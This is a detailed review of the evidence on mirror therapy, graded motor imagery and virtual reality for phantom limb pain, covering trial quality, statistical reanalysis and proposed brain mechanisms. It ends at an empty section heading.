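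*Effect of mirror therapy in the treatment of phantom limb pain* (Guemann, Olie and colleagues, 2022) covers only trials that compared mirror therapy with a placebo. It includes five, one of which reported a significant difference in pain. According to its subtitle, the review "does not find any evidence of efficacy". This is too strong, since one positive trial is some evidence, but the reviewers are right that the five trials together don't establish a benefit.

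*Efficacy of mirror therapy and virtual reality therapy* (Rajendram and colleagues, 2022) compared patients' pain before and after treatment across 15 studies. Pain fell with both therapies, according to a published response to the review. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that either therapy works.

The fifth review (Limakatso et al., 2023) is the most useful of the five because it reports differences in points on the 0–100 pain scale and separates covered-mirror trials from the rest.

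| Review | Studies pooled or compared | Mirror therapy compared with | Result (95% confidence interval) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 9 trials, 372 people | covered mirror, imagery, exercises, touch, electrical stimulation | −0.81 (−1.36 to −0.25), standardised | "fair" |
| Xie and colleagues | 10 trials, 450 people | much the same, plus routine care | −0.46 (−0.79 to −0.13), standardised, within one month | scored trial by trial |
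| Guemann and colleagues | 5 trials | placebo only | significant in one trial of five | low |
| Rajendram and colleagues | 15 studies of mirrors or virtual reality | patients' own earlier scores | pain fell with both | no controlled comparison |
| Limakatso and colleagues | 8 trials, 318 people | covered mirror, exercises, touch, electrical stimulation | −8.55 points (−14.74 to −2.35) | very low |

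### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews disagree less when their results are on one scale. If pain scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standardised difference of −0.81 in Wang and colleagues is about 20 points and the −0.46 in Xie and colleagues is about 12, compared with roughly 9 in the third review. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, from 6 to 34 points for Wang and colleagues and from 3 to 20 for Xie and colleagues.

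Standardising can also exaggerate an effect. A difference of 10 points counts as 0.4 when the standard deviation is 25 but as 1.0 when it is 10. A trial with very similar patients will therefore seem to show a bigger effect than one with varied patients, even if the average improvement was the same. This may be one reason the trials Wang and colleagues pooled gave very inconsistent results, with an I² of 82%.

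The reviewers mostly drew on the same trials, so their choice of trials matters less than one might expect. Wang et al. and Xie et al. both seem to have included a trial with mental imagery as the comparison, which Limakatso et al. left out.

The time of measurement makes some difference. Xie and colleagues' main estimate covers only the first month, and few trials lasted longer. Limakatso and colleagues write that only the Turkish trial, among their mirror therapy trials, followed patients after treatment ended, but the Cambodian trial also did so, for three months.

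The largest source of disagreement is the choice of control. Guemann and colleagues accepted only placebos, while the others also accepted treatments that might themselves relieve pain. The reviews may also differ on what counts as a placebo. Guemann and colleagues cite a trial in which disability improved at ten weeks and six months, which matches the schedule of the Dutch and German trial. If this is the same trial, they counted exercise without a mirror as a placebo, whereas Limakatso and colleagues counted it as another treatment.

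*Wirksamkeit der Spiegeltherapie bei Patienten mit Phantomschmerzen nach Amputationen der unteren Extremität* (2023), a German review, covers four trials in people who had lost a leg. Pain fell with mirror therapy in all four, but only two found a significant advantage over the comparison treatment at four weeks. The reviewers conclude that frequent, prolonged mirror therapy is effective, but that the evidence does not show that it is better than the alternatives. The first conclusion relies on the fall in pain within the mirror therapy groups, so it has the same weakness as Rajendram and colleagues' result.

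### The 2023 estimates in full

Limakatso and colleagues found 11 eligible trials with 373 participants, of whom only 37 had pain in a missing arm. The table gives their pooled results on the 0–100 pain scale. Negative numbers mean the treatment did better.

| Comparison | Trials | People | Difference (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded motor imagery against routine care, at six weeks | 2 | 30 | −21.29 (−31.55 to −11.02) | 0% |
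| Graded motor imagery against routine care, at six months | 2 | 30 or fewer | −31.17 (−46.57 to −15.78) | 0% |
| Mirror therapy against all controls | 8 | 318 | −8.55 (−14.74 to −2.35) | 61% |
| Mirror therapy against a covered mirror | 4 | 172 | −4.43 (−16.03 to 7.16) | 51% |
| Mirror therapy against other treatments | 4 | 146 | −13.12 (−15.65 to −10.59) | 0% |

The reviewers count an effect as clinically important only if the whole interval lies beyond 10 points. Two of these comparisons meet that standard: graded motor imagery against routine care, and mirror therapy against other treatments. Mirror therapy does not meet it against a covered mirror or against all controls together.

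The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low throughout, explaining that they downgraded it by two levels, for risk of bias and for small samples. But evidence from randomised trials starts at high, so downgrading it by two levels would make it low. Either they took off a third level without listing it or the rating should be "low". This hardly matters in practice, since neither rating would justify much confidence.

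#### Graded motor imagery

Graded motor imagery has the largest estimated effect but the least evidence. Neither of its two trials had a sham, so the 21-point estimate includes any benefit patients got from expecting a new and demanding programme to help. One trial contributed only nine amputees. Limakatso led the other and was one of the two people who rated the risk of bias in every trial, including that one. All 11 trials were rated high risk, so the ratings were not lenient, but an outside assessor would have been better.

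The six-month result is surprising because the advantage grew by 10 points after treatment stopped. This could happen if patients kept practising or became more active as their pain eased, but chance could also produce it in a sample this small. In the later home-based trial by Rierola‐Fochs and colleagues, the advantage shrank after treatment. Adding that trial's 36 people would more than double the number of participants, but the evidence would still lack a sham control.

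#### Mirror therapy against other treatments

The interval for mirror therapy against other treatments is suspiciously narrow. A 95% confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so

standard error = (15.65 − 10.59) ÷ 3.92 = 1.29.

With 73 people in each group, a standard error of 1.29 implies that scores had a standard deviation of only about 8 points, compared with 17 in Finn and colleagues' trial. Most likely, one trial with tightly clustered scores received most of the weight. The Turkish trial by Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues is the obvious candidate, because many of its patients had little pain left after four weeks and its 14.5-point advantage for mirror therapy is close to the pooled figure. If that is right, the four-trial estimate mostly reflects the one trial with the most extraordinary improvement.

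The reviewers also conclude that mirror therapy is better than mental visualisation. The four trials they reviewed compared mirror therapy with exercise without a mirror, phantom exercises, touch and electrical stimulation. Only the phantom exercises involved imagining movement, and patients also moved the intact limb while doing them.

### Does the benefit vanish against a covered mirror?

Mirror therapy had a 13-point advantage over other treatments and a 4-point advantage over a covered mirror. It is tempting to infer that the reflection contributes nothing, and Limakatso and colleagues do conclude that visual input is not necessary for reducing pain. But the difference between the two results needs its own test:

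standard error against a covered mirror = (16.03 + 7.16) ÷ 3.92 = 5.92

difference between the two estimates = 13.12 − 4.43 = 8.69

standard error of the difference = √(5.92² + 1.29²) = 6.1

8.69 ÷ 6.1 = 1.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.15.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the data don't show that a sham removes the benefit or that a sham leaves it unchanged. If the figure of 1.29 is too small, as seems likely, the evidence for a real difference is even weaker.

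The interval for the covered-mirror comparison includes both a 16-point benefit from the reflection, which would matter a great deal to patients, and a 7-point disadvantage. The comparison also isn't purely with covered mirrors, because three of the six control patients in Finn and colleagues' trial imagined movements instead.

Mirror therapy beat touch, exercise and electrical stimulation by more than it beat a sham. This is odd, because if those treatments relieve any pain, they should be harder to beat than a sham. Chance and the heavy weight of the Turkish trial may explain the result. The covered mirror used as a sham may also have some effect, because patients behind it still try to move the phantom. In that case, the comparison would hide a benefit that both groups received.

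### How large a trial would need to be

To detect a true difference of 10 points, a trial needs enough people for the difference to stand out from the ordinary variation between patients. The standard formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ difference².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points,

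people per group = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 100 = 98.

A trial would therefore need about 196 people, before allowing for dropouts. No trial of these treatments has come close to that size, and all four covered-mirror trials together had 172 people. The table applies the same assumptions to the trials as they were run.

| Trial | People in each group | Chance of detecting a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
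| Brodie and colleagues, covered mirror | 41 and 39 | 43% |
| Ramadugu and colleagues, covered mirror | 32 and 32 | 36% |
| Anaforoğlu Külünkoğlu and colleagues, phantom exercises | 20 and 20 | 24% |
| Rierola‐Fochs and colleagues, graded motor imagery | 18 and 18 | 22% |
| Cape Town trial, graded motor imagery | 11 and 10 | 15% |
| Finn and colleagues, covered mirror or imagery | 9 and 6 | 11% |
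| Chan and colleagues, covered mirror | 6 and 6 | 10% |

These percentages cast doubt on Guemann and colleagues' method of counting significant trials. If seeing the reflection reduces pain by 10 points, the chances of a significant result in the four covered-mirror trials in the table add up to 1.0, so on average one of the four would be significant. Guemann and colleagues found one significant trial in five. That is roughly what a real and worthwhile benefit would produce, so it can't be evidence against one. It isn't strong evidence for one either, because the patients weren't blinded, and that could produce a single positive trial even if the mirror had no effect.

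Researchers could manage with fewer people by taking account of each person's starting pain. Much of the variation in final scores arises because some people had more pain to begin with, and a statistical adjustment can remove that part. Oatway, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a novel sensory discrimination training device*, planned their trial this way, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between first and final scores. The same correlation would reduce the number above to

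98 × (1 − 0.7²) = 50 people per group.

That is still more than any trial in the table had, but several hospitals together could recruit 100 people. Oatway and colleagues aimed to recruit 100 people across the United Kingdom to take part from home.

### Why a covered mirror doesn't blind anyone

A placebo pill looks like the real drug, but patients given a covered mirror can see that it is covered. Anyone who has read about mirror therapy, or given informed consent to a trial of it, can work out that the reflection is supposed to be the treatment. In some trials, the control patients also knew they would get the open mirror later, so they had little reason to expect much from the covered one.

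Limakatso and colleagues judged that three of the 11 trials had adequately blinded the people who collected the scores. Blinding assessors prevents them from nudging a patient towards a lower number or recording a vague answer generously, but it can't correct the patient's own bias. Oatway and colleagues cite guidance from Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, that a trial with self-reported outcomes counts as having blind assessment only if the patients were successfully blinded.

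Most of these biases favour the open mirror, so its 4-point advantage over a covered mirror is less impressive than it looks. Any harm from the covered mirror would also inflate that advantage. The only obvious bias in the other direction is that a covered mirror may do some good.

#### What a better sham looks like

Oatway and colleagues' trial shows how much work it takes to make a convincing sham. They are testing sensory discrimination training, in which patients feel electrical pulses on the residual limb, judge them and learn whether they were right. The placebo device looks identical but delivers no pulses and requires no responses.

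To stop participants from guessing which device they have, the team tells them that the trial has four groups: an interactive device, a non-interactive device and a placebo version of each. The trial actually has only two groups, the interactive device and a placebo that does nothing. Participants also hear that some electrical currents are too weak to feel. An ethics committee approved this deception, and participants do know their true chance of getting a placebo, 50%. At the end the researchers will check whether the blinding worked. The research assistant who explains the device knows which version each person has, so the assistant could still convey some enthusiasm to participants.

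A mirror trial can't copy this exactly, because patients can see whether there is a limb in the mirror. But it could still give both groups a treatment that seems worthwhile. Lendaro and colleagues did this with virtual limbs, and both of their groups expected similar benefit. For mirror therapy, researchers could compare two kinds of reflection and tell patients only that the trial is about visual feedback. They should also ask patients before treatment how much they expect to improve, and afterwards which treatment they think they had.

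### How much expectation could explain

Lendaro and colleagues estimate that the placebo response in drug trials for phantom limb pain, meaning the whole improvement in a group that receives a placebo, is about 20%. That is 10 points for someone who starts at 50 on the 0–100 scale, and 14 points for someone who starts at 70.

This biases a trial when the treatment group expects more than the control group. If the treatment group had the full response and the control group had none, the trial would show a difference of 10 points or more even if the treatment had no specific effect. Real control groups usually have a partial response. But the pooled advantage of mirror therapy over all controls is only 8.55 points, so unequal expectations could in principle account for all of it.

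The 21-point advantage of graded motor imagery is harder to explain in this way, because it is about twice the response to a pill for someone who starts at 50. However, the response to a pill may be a poor guide to the response to a six-week programme. The 43-point fall with touch in the Cambodian trial suggests that attention and expectation can sometimes have a much larger effect.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

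More recent reviews have added few controlled comparisons. In their 2025 survey of mirror therapy protocols, Limakatso and colleagues included 32 studies, of which only 14 were randomised trials and 11 were case studies. They suspect that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and note that clinicians do not always get results as good as those published.

Their own data fit this suspicion. Nine of the 11 case studies counted as effective, compared with eight of the 14 randomised trials. Clinicians have little reason to write up a patient who doesn't improve. The same problem may explain their finding that treatment works better in clinics than at home. Fifteen of the 18 studies done entirely in clinics counted as effective, compared with six of the 14 that involved practice at home. The reviewers attribute this to poor adherence at home, which is plausible, but eight of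 the 15 successful clinic studies were case studies.

The 2023 review included a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its precision, which tends to look lopsided when small unfavourable trials are missing. The reviewers saw no sign of a problem, but this offers little reassurance because the shape of a plot is hard to judge from eight trials.

In *Beyond traditional therapies*, Chung, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared treatments for long-lasting phantom limb pain in a network meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials. This method estimates how two treatments compare when no trial has tested them against each other, by using trials of each against a common control. They concluded that the best treatment was repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses to the brain. It beat a placebo or sham by 29 points on the 0–100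 scale (95% confidence interval 12 to 46), based on evidence they rated as moderate quality.

This is a much better result than mirror therapy has achieved against a covered mirror, although the trials had different patients, and the reviewers stress that there were few trials and none reported long-term results. It also shows that a physical treatment for phantom limb pain can do much better than a sham in trials.

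Reviews of extended reality have found few studies with control groups. About three-quarters of the 16 studies in *Realidad virtual como tratamiento* (Marin-Ortega, 2025) had none, and the median study had ten participants. *Use of virtual reality for the management of phantom limb pain* reaches a hopeful conclusion about virtual reality but also reports low-quality studies and a lack of long-term data. Farhan and colleagues did not pool their ten pain studies because the scales, treatments and times of measurement varied too much. They downgraded the evidence on all five GRADE criteria.

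An average of such studies would not mean much anyway, and Lendaro and colleagues' trial also had no sham or untreated group, so there is still no pooled estimate of a virtual limb's specific effect.

### Is weak evidence enough?

A clinician could accept all of these criticisms and still offer mirror therapy. Very low certainty means the true effect is unknown, but the treatment may be worth trying if little can go wrong. The alternatives are not obviously better, since the common drugs have mostly failed to beat placebo, and Chung and colleagues found that morphine raised the odds of side effects sixfold.

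Reviewers also hold these trials to a standard that none could meet. Patients have to see the reflection for the treatment to happen, so perfect blinding is impossible. Limakatso and colleagues also marked down every trial for using a pain scale that hasn't been validated in amputees, although they knew of no scale that had been. Even the best possible trial would therefore be rated "high risk", so readers can learn little from that rating about which trials deserve more trust.

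But if patients' expectations account for 8 points of relief, that bias is just as large whether or not researchers could have prevented it. The argument does support changing what reviewers ask for. They can't demand a trial in which patients don't know what they are looking at, but they can demand equally credible treatments, enough patients and concealed allocation. Few trials have met even two of these three requirements.

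The case for using a treatment on weak evidence is strongest for an ordinary mirror, because it costs little and patients can learn the exercises in one visit. In their 2025 review, however, Limakatso and colleagues warn that too much practice can aggravate pain or cause fatigue, stiffness or spasms in the phantom, and they advise starting with simple movements. The case is weaker for graded motor imagery, which can take 25 hours of a patient's time, and weaker still for a system that needs electrodes, special software and 30 hours with a therapist. Treatments that take more time and money should have stronger evidence that the extra parts add a benefit.

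Expert advice is more favourable than the trial results. Limakatso and Parker (2021) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds until they agree or clearly will not. Of the treatments for phantom limb pain that the panel considered, mirror therapy had the highest agreement that it works, and the panel also endorsed graded motor imagery. This explains why the treatments are so widely used, but it isn't independent evidence that they work, because the experts' opinions rest on the same small trials and on patients who improved in their own clinics. Limakatso also led one of the two trials of graded motor imagery in the pooled estimate and was the lead author of both reviews that cite the panel's endorsement.

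Oatway and colleagues cite two sources on how large a benefit must be to matter in chronic pain. Recommendations from an international group on pain trials treat a 10 to 20% reduction in pain as the smallest important change, and guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence accept a difference between groups of 10% of the scale, or 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Mirror therapy's average advantage over all controls is just under 10 points, and its advantage over a covered mirror is less than 5.

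A clinician can therefore honestly offer mirror therapy if they tell the patient that some people improve a lot, that nobody knows whether the reflection causes the improvement, and that it makes sense to stop if a few weeks of practice bring no relief.

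## What might make these treatments work

It is uncertain whether mirrors, imagined movements and virtual limbs relieve phantom limb pain by more than attention and expectation would. If they do, there are several possible explanations, each of which depends on a different part of the treatment. For example, the benefit might come from seeing a limb, in which case a covered mirror should not help, or from trying to move the missing limb, in which case patients may not need a mirror or a screen. Researchers can test these explanations by adding or removing one part of the treatment at a time.

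### Restoring the brain's map of the body

The best-known explanation concerns the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain that processes touch and body position. Each part of the strip handles one part of the body, forming a map in which the hand area lies close to the face area. Amputating an arm cuts off the hand area's usual input. In the 1990s, Herta Flor and colleagues found that neighbouring areas seemed to spread into the hand area, and that amputees with more of this spread had more phantom limb pain. They proposed that the altered map might be the basis of the pain.

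On this account, mirror therapy restores signals to the hand area, the neighbouring areas retreat, and the pain falls as the map returns to normal. Zaheer and colleagues argue that a reflection can do this because the brain relies on vision more than on bodily sensation. Ramachandran also thought vision could undo a harmful change in the brain, but in 1996 he emphasised a different change, learned paralysis of the phantom.

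If the explanation is right, a treatment must stimulate the missing limb's part of the brain's map of the body, through sight, movement or touch. In people who improve, the map should return towards normal before their pain falls.

#### Brain scans before and after treatment

In *Mirror therapy for phantom limb pain: Brain changes and the role of body representation* (2014), Foell, Bekrater-Bodmann and colleagues gave 13 arm amputees four weeks of daily mirror therapy. Eleven of them also moved their hands and lips in a brain scanner before and after the treatment. Pain fell by an average of 27%. This decrease was related to a return of the brain's map of the body towards normal, and to lower activity in the inferior parietal cortex, a region involved in pain and in whether a person relates a seen limb to their own body.

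*The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* (Montgomery, Pate and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research that measured brain activity, describes a similar result with augmented reality from Thøgersen and colleagues (2020). Eight arm amputees enrolled, and seven finished the eight 45-minute home sessions over two weeks. They used muscle signals to control a virtual hand that matched the phantom they felt. Pain fell by 32%. Activity in the somatosensory cortex also fell, and the lip area moved about 4.6 millimetres towards its normal position. Both changes correlated with lower pain. But only six people had usable scans, the shift could be measured in only five of them, and it was not quite statistically significant.

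Neither study had a control group, so the correlations do not show that changes in the map relieved the pain. Pain relief could instead have changed the scans, because people in less pain may move their lips and phantom hand more freely in the scanner.

Regression to the mean could also have changed both the pain and the map. If severe pain distorts a scan, patients who enrolled during an unusually bad week will show the largest fall in pain and the largest "recovery" of the map, even if the treatment did nothing.

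Chance is another problem in samples this small. With 11 people, a correlation must be at least 0.60 to reach statistical significance, and with five it must be at least 0.88. A significant correlation is therefore likely to look stronger than it really is.

A randomised control group would show whether the treatment changed the map. To show that the new map relieved the pain, researchers would also have to change the map in some other way and see whether the pain changed too.

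#### What controlled studies found

Montgomery and colleagues limited their search to studies published from 2015 to 2025, which excluded Foell and colleagues' study, and found seven. Only two of the seven tested mirror therapy, and their results conflicted. Montgomery and colleagues nevertheless write that mirror therapy trials "showed consistent reductions" in phantom limb pain along with more normal brain activity.

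The favourable study is a 2019 imaging study by Chan and colleagues, separate from the 2007 trial. Nine leg amputees had four weeks of mirror therapy, and their pain fell by 46%. Before treatment, pictures of feet activated their sensorimotor cortex (the areas for touch and movement) more than they did in nine people without amputations. This response weakened as their pain fell. Montgomery and colleagues interpret the change as a return to normal, but the study had no amputees who went without mirror therapy, so patients may have responded less to pictures of feet because they had spent a month watching a reflected foot.

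The other study is a much stronger test. Gunduz and colleagues (2021) randomised 112 people who had lost a leg through injury. Half had 20 sessions of mirror therapy and half used a covered mirror. Within each half, some also received transcranial direct current stimulation, a weak electric current through the scalp, and others received a sham version. Mirror therapy did not significantly reduce pain or change the motor cortex. But the researchers measured the hand's part of the motor cortex, so they could have missed a change in the leg's part.

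This trial was larger than any of the four in the pooled covered-mirror estimate. If scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, it had about a 56% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit from the mirror. Its result is therefore evidence against a benefit of that size, but doesn't rule one out.

The current reduced pain by about 10 points more than the sham on the 0–100 scale. Fifteen arm amputees completed a 2019 trial by Kikkert and colleagues, each receiving both real and sham current while moving the phantom hand. One real session reduced pain by roughly 30 to 50% compared with the sham, for up to a week. Because the researchers controlled the current, this is better evidence about causes than a correlation between two things that both changed during treatment.

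But in Kikkert and colleagues' trial, pain relief was associated with less activity in the missing hand's area of the cortex. If the pain came from that area losing its proper function, we would expect relief to be associated with more activity there.

#### Does the map change at all?

A more basic problem with this explanation is that there may be no large change to reverse. In *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015) found that phantom limb pain in arm amputees did not depend on how much the map had changed. In *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016) used a very powerful scanner and found separate areas for the fingers of the missing hand decades after amputation.

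These studies scanned people only after they had lost the arm. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three people both before and after the operation. Finding them took seven years. Most of the eighteen potential participants could not have the first scans or complete the later ones.

The three had two scans before the amputation and further scans three and six months afterwards. One also had a scan at a year and a half, and another at five years. In the scanner they tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation they made the same finger movements with the phantom.

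The hand and lip areas stayed in place in all three people, and the lip area did not spread into the hand area. To test how similar the activity was before and after amputation, the researchers trained a computer program to tell pairs of fingers apart using the earlier scans, then tested it on the phantom fingers. At each person's last scan, the program was right about 90% of the time for two people and 67% for the third, compared with 50% for guessing. The third person was scanned five years after amputation and had had trouble moving the hand even before losing it. Scans of 26 other arm amputees, on average more than 23 years after amputation, showed a similar pattern.

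Schone and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have found a spread that never happened. Those studies measured responses to moving or touching the remaining body parts, and assigned each point in the cortex to whichever part activated it most. If researchers leave out the phantom hand, this method can assign the hand area to the lips even when the lips activate it only weakly. The team analysed its own data with and without the phantom hand, and got this misleading result when it left the hand out.

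In the 2025 study, the centre of the lip area varied from one scan to the next even in the 16 people with both hands. Without such a comparison, the shift of a few millimetres that Thøgersen and colleagues found in five patients could be ordinary variation.

The 2025 study included only three people, so it can't show what happens in every amputee, and it did not test a treatment. Other research suggests that a hand area can respond to the phantom hand and to neighbouring body parts at the same time. But if most amputees keep the original map, these treatments can't usually work by restoring it. Makin and Flor, who had disagreed about the role of the map, note in their joint review, *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (2020), that brain activity during phantom hand movements also correlates with pain, so the preserved hand area may be involved.

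Even a clear change in the map would not explain the pain. Ortiz-Catalan (2026) points out in *Theoretical foundations of Progressive Motor Training (PMT) for Phantom Limb Pain* that musicians and footballers have altered maps after years of practice and don't develop nerve pain as a result.

### Matching what patients see to what they try to do

Harris proposed in 1999 that pain can arise when movements do not have the expected result. Someone who tries to open a missing hand neither sees nor feels it open. Harris compared this conflict to motion sickness, in which the eyes and the balance organs disagree. On this theory, a mirror relieves pain by showing the expected movement. *From Limb Salvage to Prosthetic Rehabilitation After Severe Traumatic Hand Injury*, a 2026 case report, still gives this as the likely reason that mirror therapy works.

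For the treatment to work, patients would then need to see a limb move when they try to move. A covered mirror should do nothing, and might make pain worse by encouraging movements that have no visible result. Control patients' pain rose in the small American trials, which fits this prediction. But the pooled advantage of an open mirror over a covered one is small and might be zero, which doesn't fit.

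McCabe and others have used mirrors to create such a conflict in people who have both arms. The person moves both hands together, then moves them differently while the mirror still shows them moving together. *Sensorimotor Incongruence and Body Perception* reports that at least some participants in its experiment came to feel the reflection as a third limb. A conflict between vision and movement can therefore change how people perceive their bodies, but this does not show that it can cause lasting pain.

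Ortiz-Catalan thinks other evidence refutes Harris's theory. If movement without feedback caused pain, people who can move their phantom should have more pain, but studies find they usually have less. Weiss and colleagues (2022) proposed a newer version of the theory, in which the brain keeps predicting sensations from the missing limb and treats the repeated errors as a threat. Ortiz-Catalan makes the same objection to it.

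The objection is weaker than it looks, because Harris's theory would predict less pain in people with a mobile phantom if feeling movement can make up for not seeing it. These people generally feel the phantom move, so they get some of the feedback they expect. People with a frozen phantom try to move it and feel nothing, so they should have the greatest conflict.

Ortiz-Catalan's other objections are stronger. Every amputee loses the normal feedback, but many never have phantom limb pain. In others it starts years after the amputation, when they may have long since stopped trying to move the limb. In a study by his group, only one of 14 people whose arm was numbed by a nerve block reported phantom limb pain, which suggests that losing feedback for a few hours is rarely enough to cause it.

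### Accepting the seen limb as one's own

A third possibility is that patients come to feel that the limb they see belongs to them. The brain would then replace its sense of a missing, cramped or distorted limb with that of a healthy one, and the pain would fade. For this to work, the image would have to look real and be in the right place. Relief should be greatest in patients who feel most strongly that the limb is theirs.

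Sight can change what people feel in a phantom limb. *Have I Been Touched?* describes one of Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran's patients, who saw his left hand reflected where he felt his missing right hand to be. When the experimenter stroked a finger of his left hand, the patient felt a touch at the matching point on the phantom.

There is also some evidence that the position of the image matters. In Foell and colleagues' study, mirror therapy helped less if patients had a telescoped phantom, which feels shortened, as if the hand had moved towards the residual limb. A mirror shows the hand at its normal distance, so these patients see it in one place and feel it in another. Thøgersen and colleagues recruited people with telescoped phantoms and matched the virtual hand to what they felt. Patients who felt more strongly that the virtual hand was part of their body had less pain, but this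 feeling did not grow during treatment, so it can't easily explain why their pain fell.

A direct test of ownership was also disappointing. In *Agency over Phantom Limb Enhanced by Short-Term Mirror Therapy*, nine arm amputees used a mirror for about 15 minutes. Their sense of controlling the phantom (agency) increased, but ownership rose only slightly and pain hardly changed. Neither feeling correlated with the change in pain. One session may be too short to relieve pain, so ownership could still help over several weeks. According to *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses*, the link between phantom limb pain and feeling that a limb is part of the body is speculative.

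Mirror neurons are a separate possible explanation. These brain cells fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, so watching a limb move might activate the circuits for moving one. The patient would then need to see movement, but would not need to feel that the limb was their own. *Mirror Neurons and Pain* reports that most of its 21 studies did not measure mirror-neuron activity but inferred it from patients' improvement.

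### Giving the missing limb's circuits something to do

Vision is unimportant in Ortiz-Catalan's own explanation, which he set out in *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses* (2018). "Stochastic" means random, and the entanglement is between networks of nerve cells.

After an amputation, the circuits that used to move and feel the limb are used much less, and their activity becomes unstable. By chance, some of their cells may fire at the same time as cells in the network that produces pain. Cells that repeatedly fire together tend to form stronger connections, so activity in the limb's circuits might come to trigger pain. Training the phantom to move would put these circuits back into regular use and gradually weaken their links with the pain network.

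The hypothesis explains why only some amputees have pain and why it can start at any time, but this is not strong evidence for it, because chance can explain almost any pattern of pain. Its claims about treatment are easier to test. It predicts that patients must use the missing limb's own circuits to get relief, and that more use should bring more relief. Controlling a virtual limb with the intact arm should help less than controlling it with the residual limb. Lasting relief should not require a headset, and blind amputees should benefit from the same training.

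Zaheer and colleagues found that phantom exercises improved the results of mirror therapy, which fits this explanation, although the patients who did the exercises also had more treatment time. The fall in brain activity in Kikkert and colleagues' 2019 trial fits less well, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because practice can make movement more efficient. It does show that more brain activity isn't a reliable sign of less pain.

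#### What the failed prediction means

Researchers have tested one clear prediction of the hypothesis, that trying to move the phantom should relieve more pain than imagining the movement. There is good evidence that the two differ. Karen Reilly explains in IASP's *The moving phantom. Motor execution or motor imagery?* that when amputees move a phantom, the limb feels as if it has changed position. Imagined movements don't have this effect, and they take less time. In the 2025 scans, trying to move the phantom activated the sensorimotor cortex more than imagining it did.

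But in Lendaro and colleagues' trial, execution was no better than imagery. The strength of this evidence depends on how large an advantage one expected. Execution did 0.68 points worse on the Pain Rating Index, with a standard error of about 2.17. If its true advantage were d points, the relative likelihood of such a result would be

exp(−(d + 0.68)² ÷ (2 × 2.17²)).

This is 0.95 if the treatments are equal, 0.47 if execution is 2 points better and 0.10 if it is 4 points better. The result is therefore about ten times as likely with no difference as with the 4-point advantage the team designed the trial to detect, but only twice as likely as with a 2-point advantage. The prediction of a large advantage has failed, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a small one.

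If the treatments work about equally well, they may share an effective ingredient. Both involve planning a movement of the missing limb, and *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands* reports that the brain networks for executed and imagined phantom movements overlap but also differ significantly. Both groups also watched a virtual limb, so the shared ingredient could be visual, which would contradict Ortiz-Catalan's view. Lendaro and colleagues suggest that execution and imagery could instead work by different mechanisms and happen to give similar relief. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities or rule out a nonspecific response in both groups.

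Ortiz-Catalan's 2026 paper gives another reason for the equal results. The imagery group practised more movements, and more complex ones, because the execution group had to wait for the software to learn each muscle pattern. He suggests that imagining complex movements used more of the cortex and executing simple ones used more of the deeper brain areas, so both groups used the limb's circuits about equally overall.

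This may be true, but he proposed it after seeing the result, and the trial included no brain scans. If execution had worked better, he would have counted that as support for the hypothesis, so he can't also count the lack of a difference as support. He can still fairly claim that the trial did not test the hypothesis under equal conditions.

He has proposed ways to check this. If he is right, brain scans should show that the two treatments, as the trial delivered them, activate a similar volume of brain tissue. That result would support his account of the trial, but it wouldn't show that the activity relieves pain. A better test would randomly assign people to execute or imagine equally complex movements, with the same amount of practice. He predicts that execution would then relieve more pain. If it didn't, the claim that relief depends on how much patients use the limb's circuits would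 be hard to defend.

He has also designed a treatment called Progressive Motor Training, in which patients perform the phantom movements they can manage and imagine the rest. It needs no electrodes, so patients could start soon after surgery, but nobody has yet tested whether it works.

### Attention and expectation

Any treatment can reduce pain by holding patients' attention and leading them to expect relief. Expecting relief can change how the brain processes pain as well as what patients report. If these effects explain the benefit, treatments that are equally absorbing and convincing should work equally well, whatever patients see or do.

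Several results fit this prediction. Patients found execution and imagery equally credible and got similar relief from each. In Cambodia, stroking the residual limb did about as well as mirror therapy. In Gunduz and colleagues' trial, pain fell by about 26 points overall, but the real current added only about 10 and the mirror had no detectable effect. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as expectation, regression to the mean or the movements patients made behind either kind of mirror.

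Some findings are harder to explain by expectation. In complex regional pain syndrome, Moseley found that the order of the stages in graded motor imagery mattered, though all patients did the same exercises. Distraction alone can't explain relief that lasts for months. Foell and colleagues' finding about telescoped phantoms also seems to favour a perceptual explanation, but expectation could play a part there, because patients who see the hand in the wrong place may find the treatment less convincing.

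Attention and expectation affect many kinds of pain, so this explanation needs the fewest new assumptions of the five. It also predicts the small difference between open and covered mirrors better than the explanations that depend on vision. But it does not rule out a specific effect.

### Signals from the residual limb

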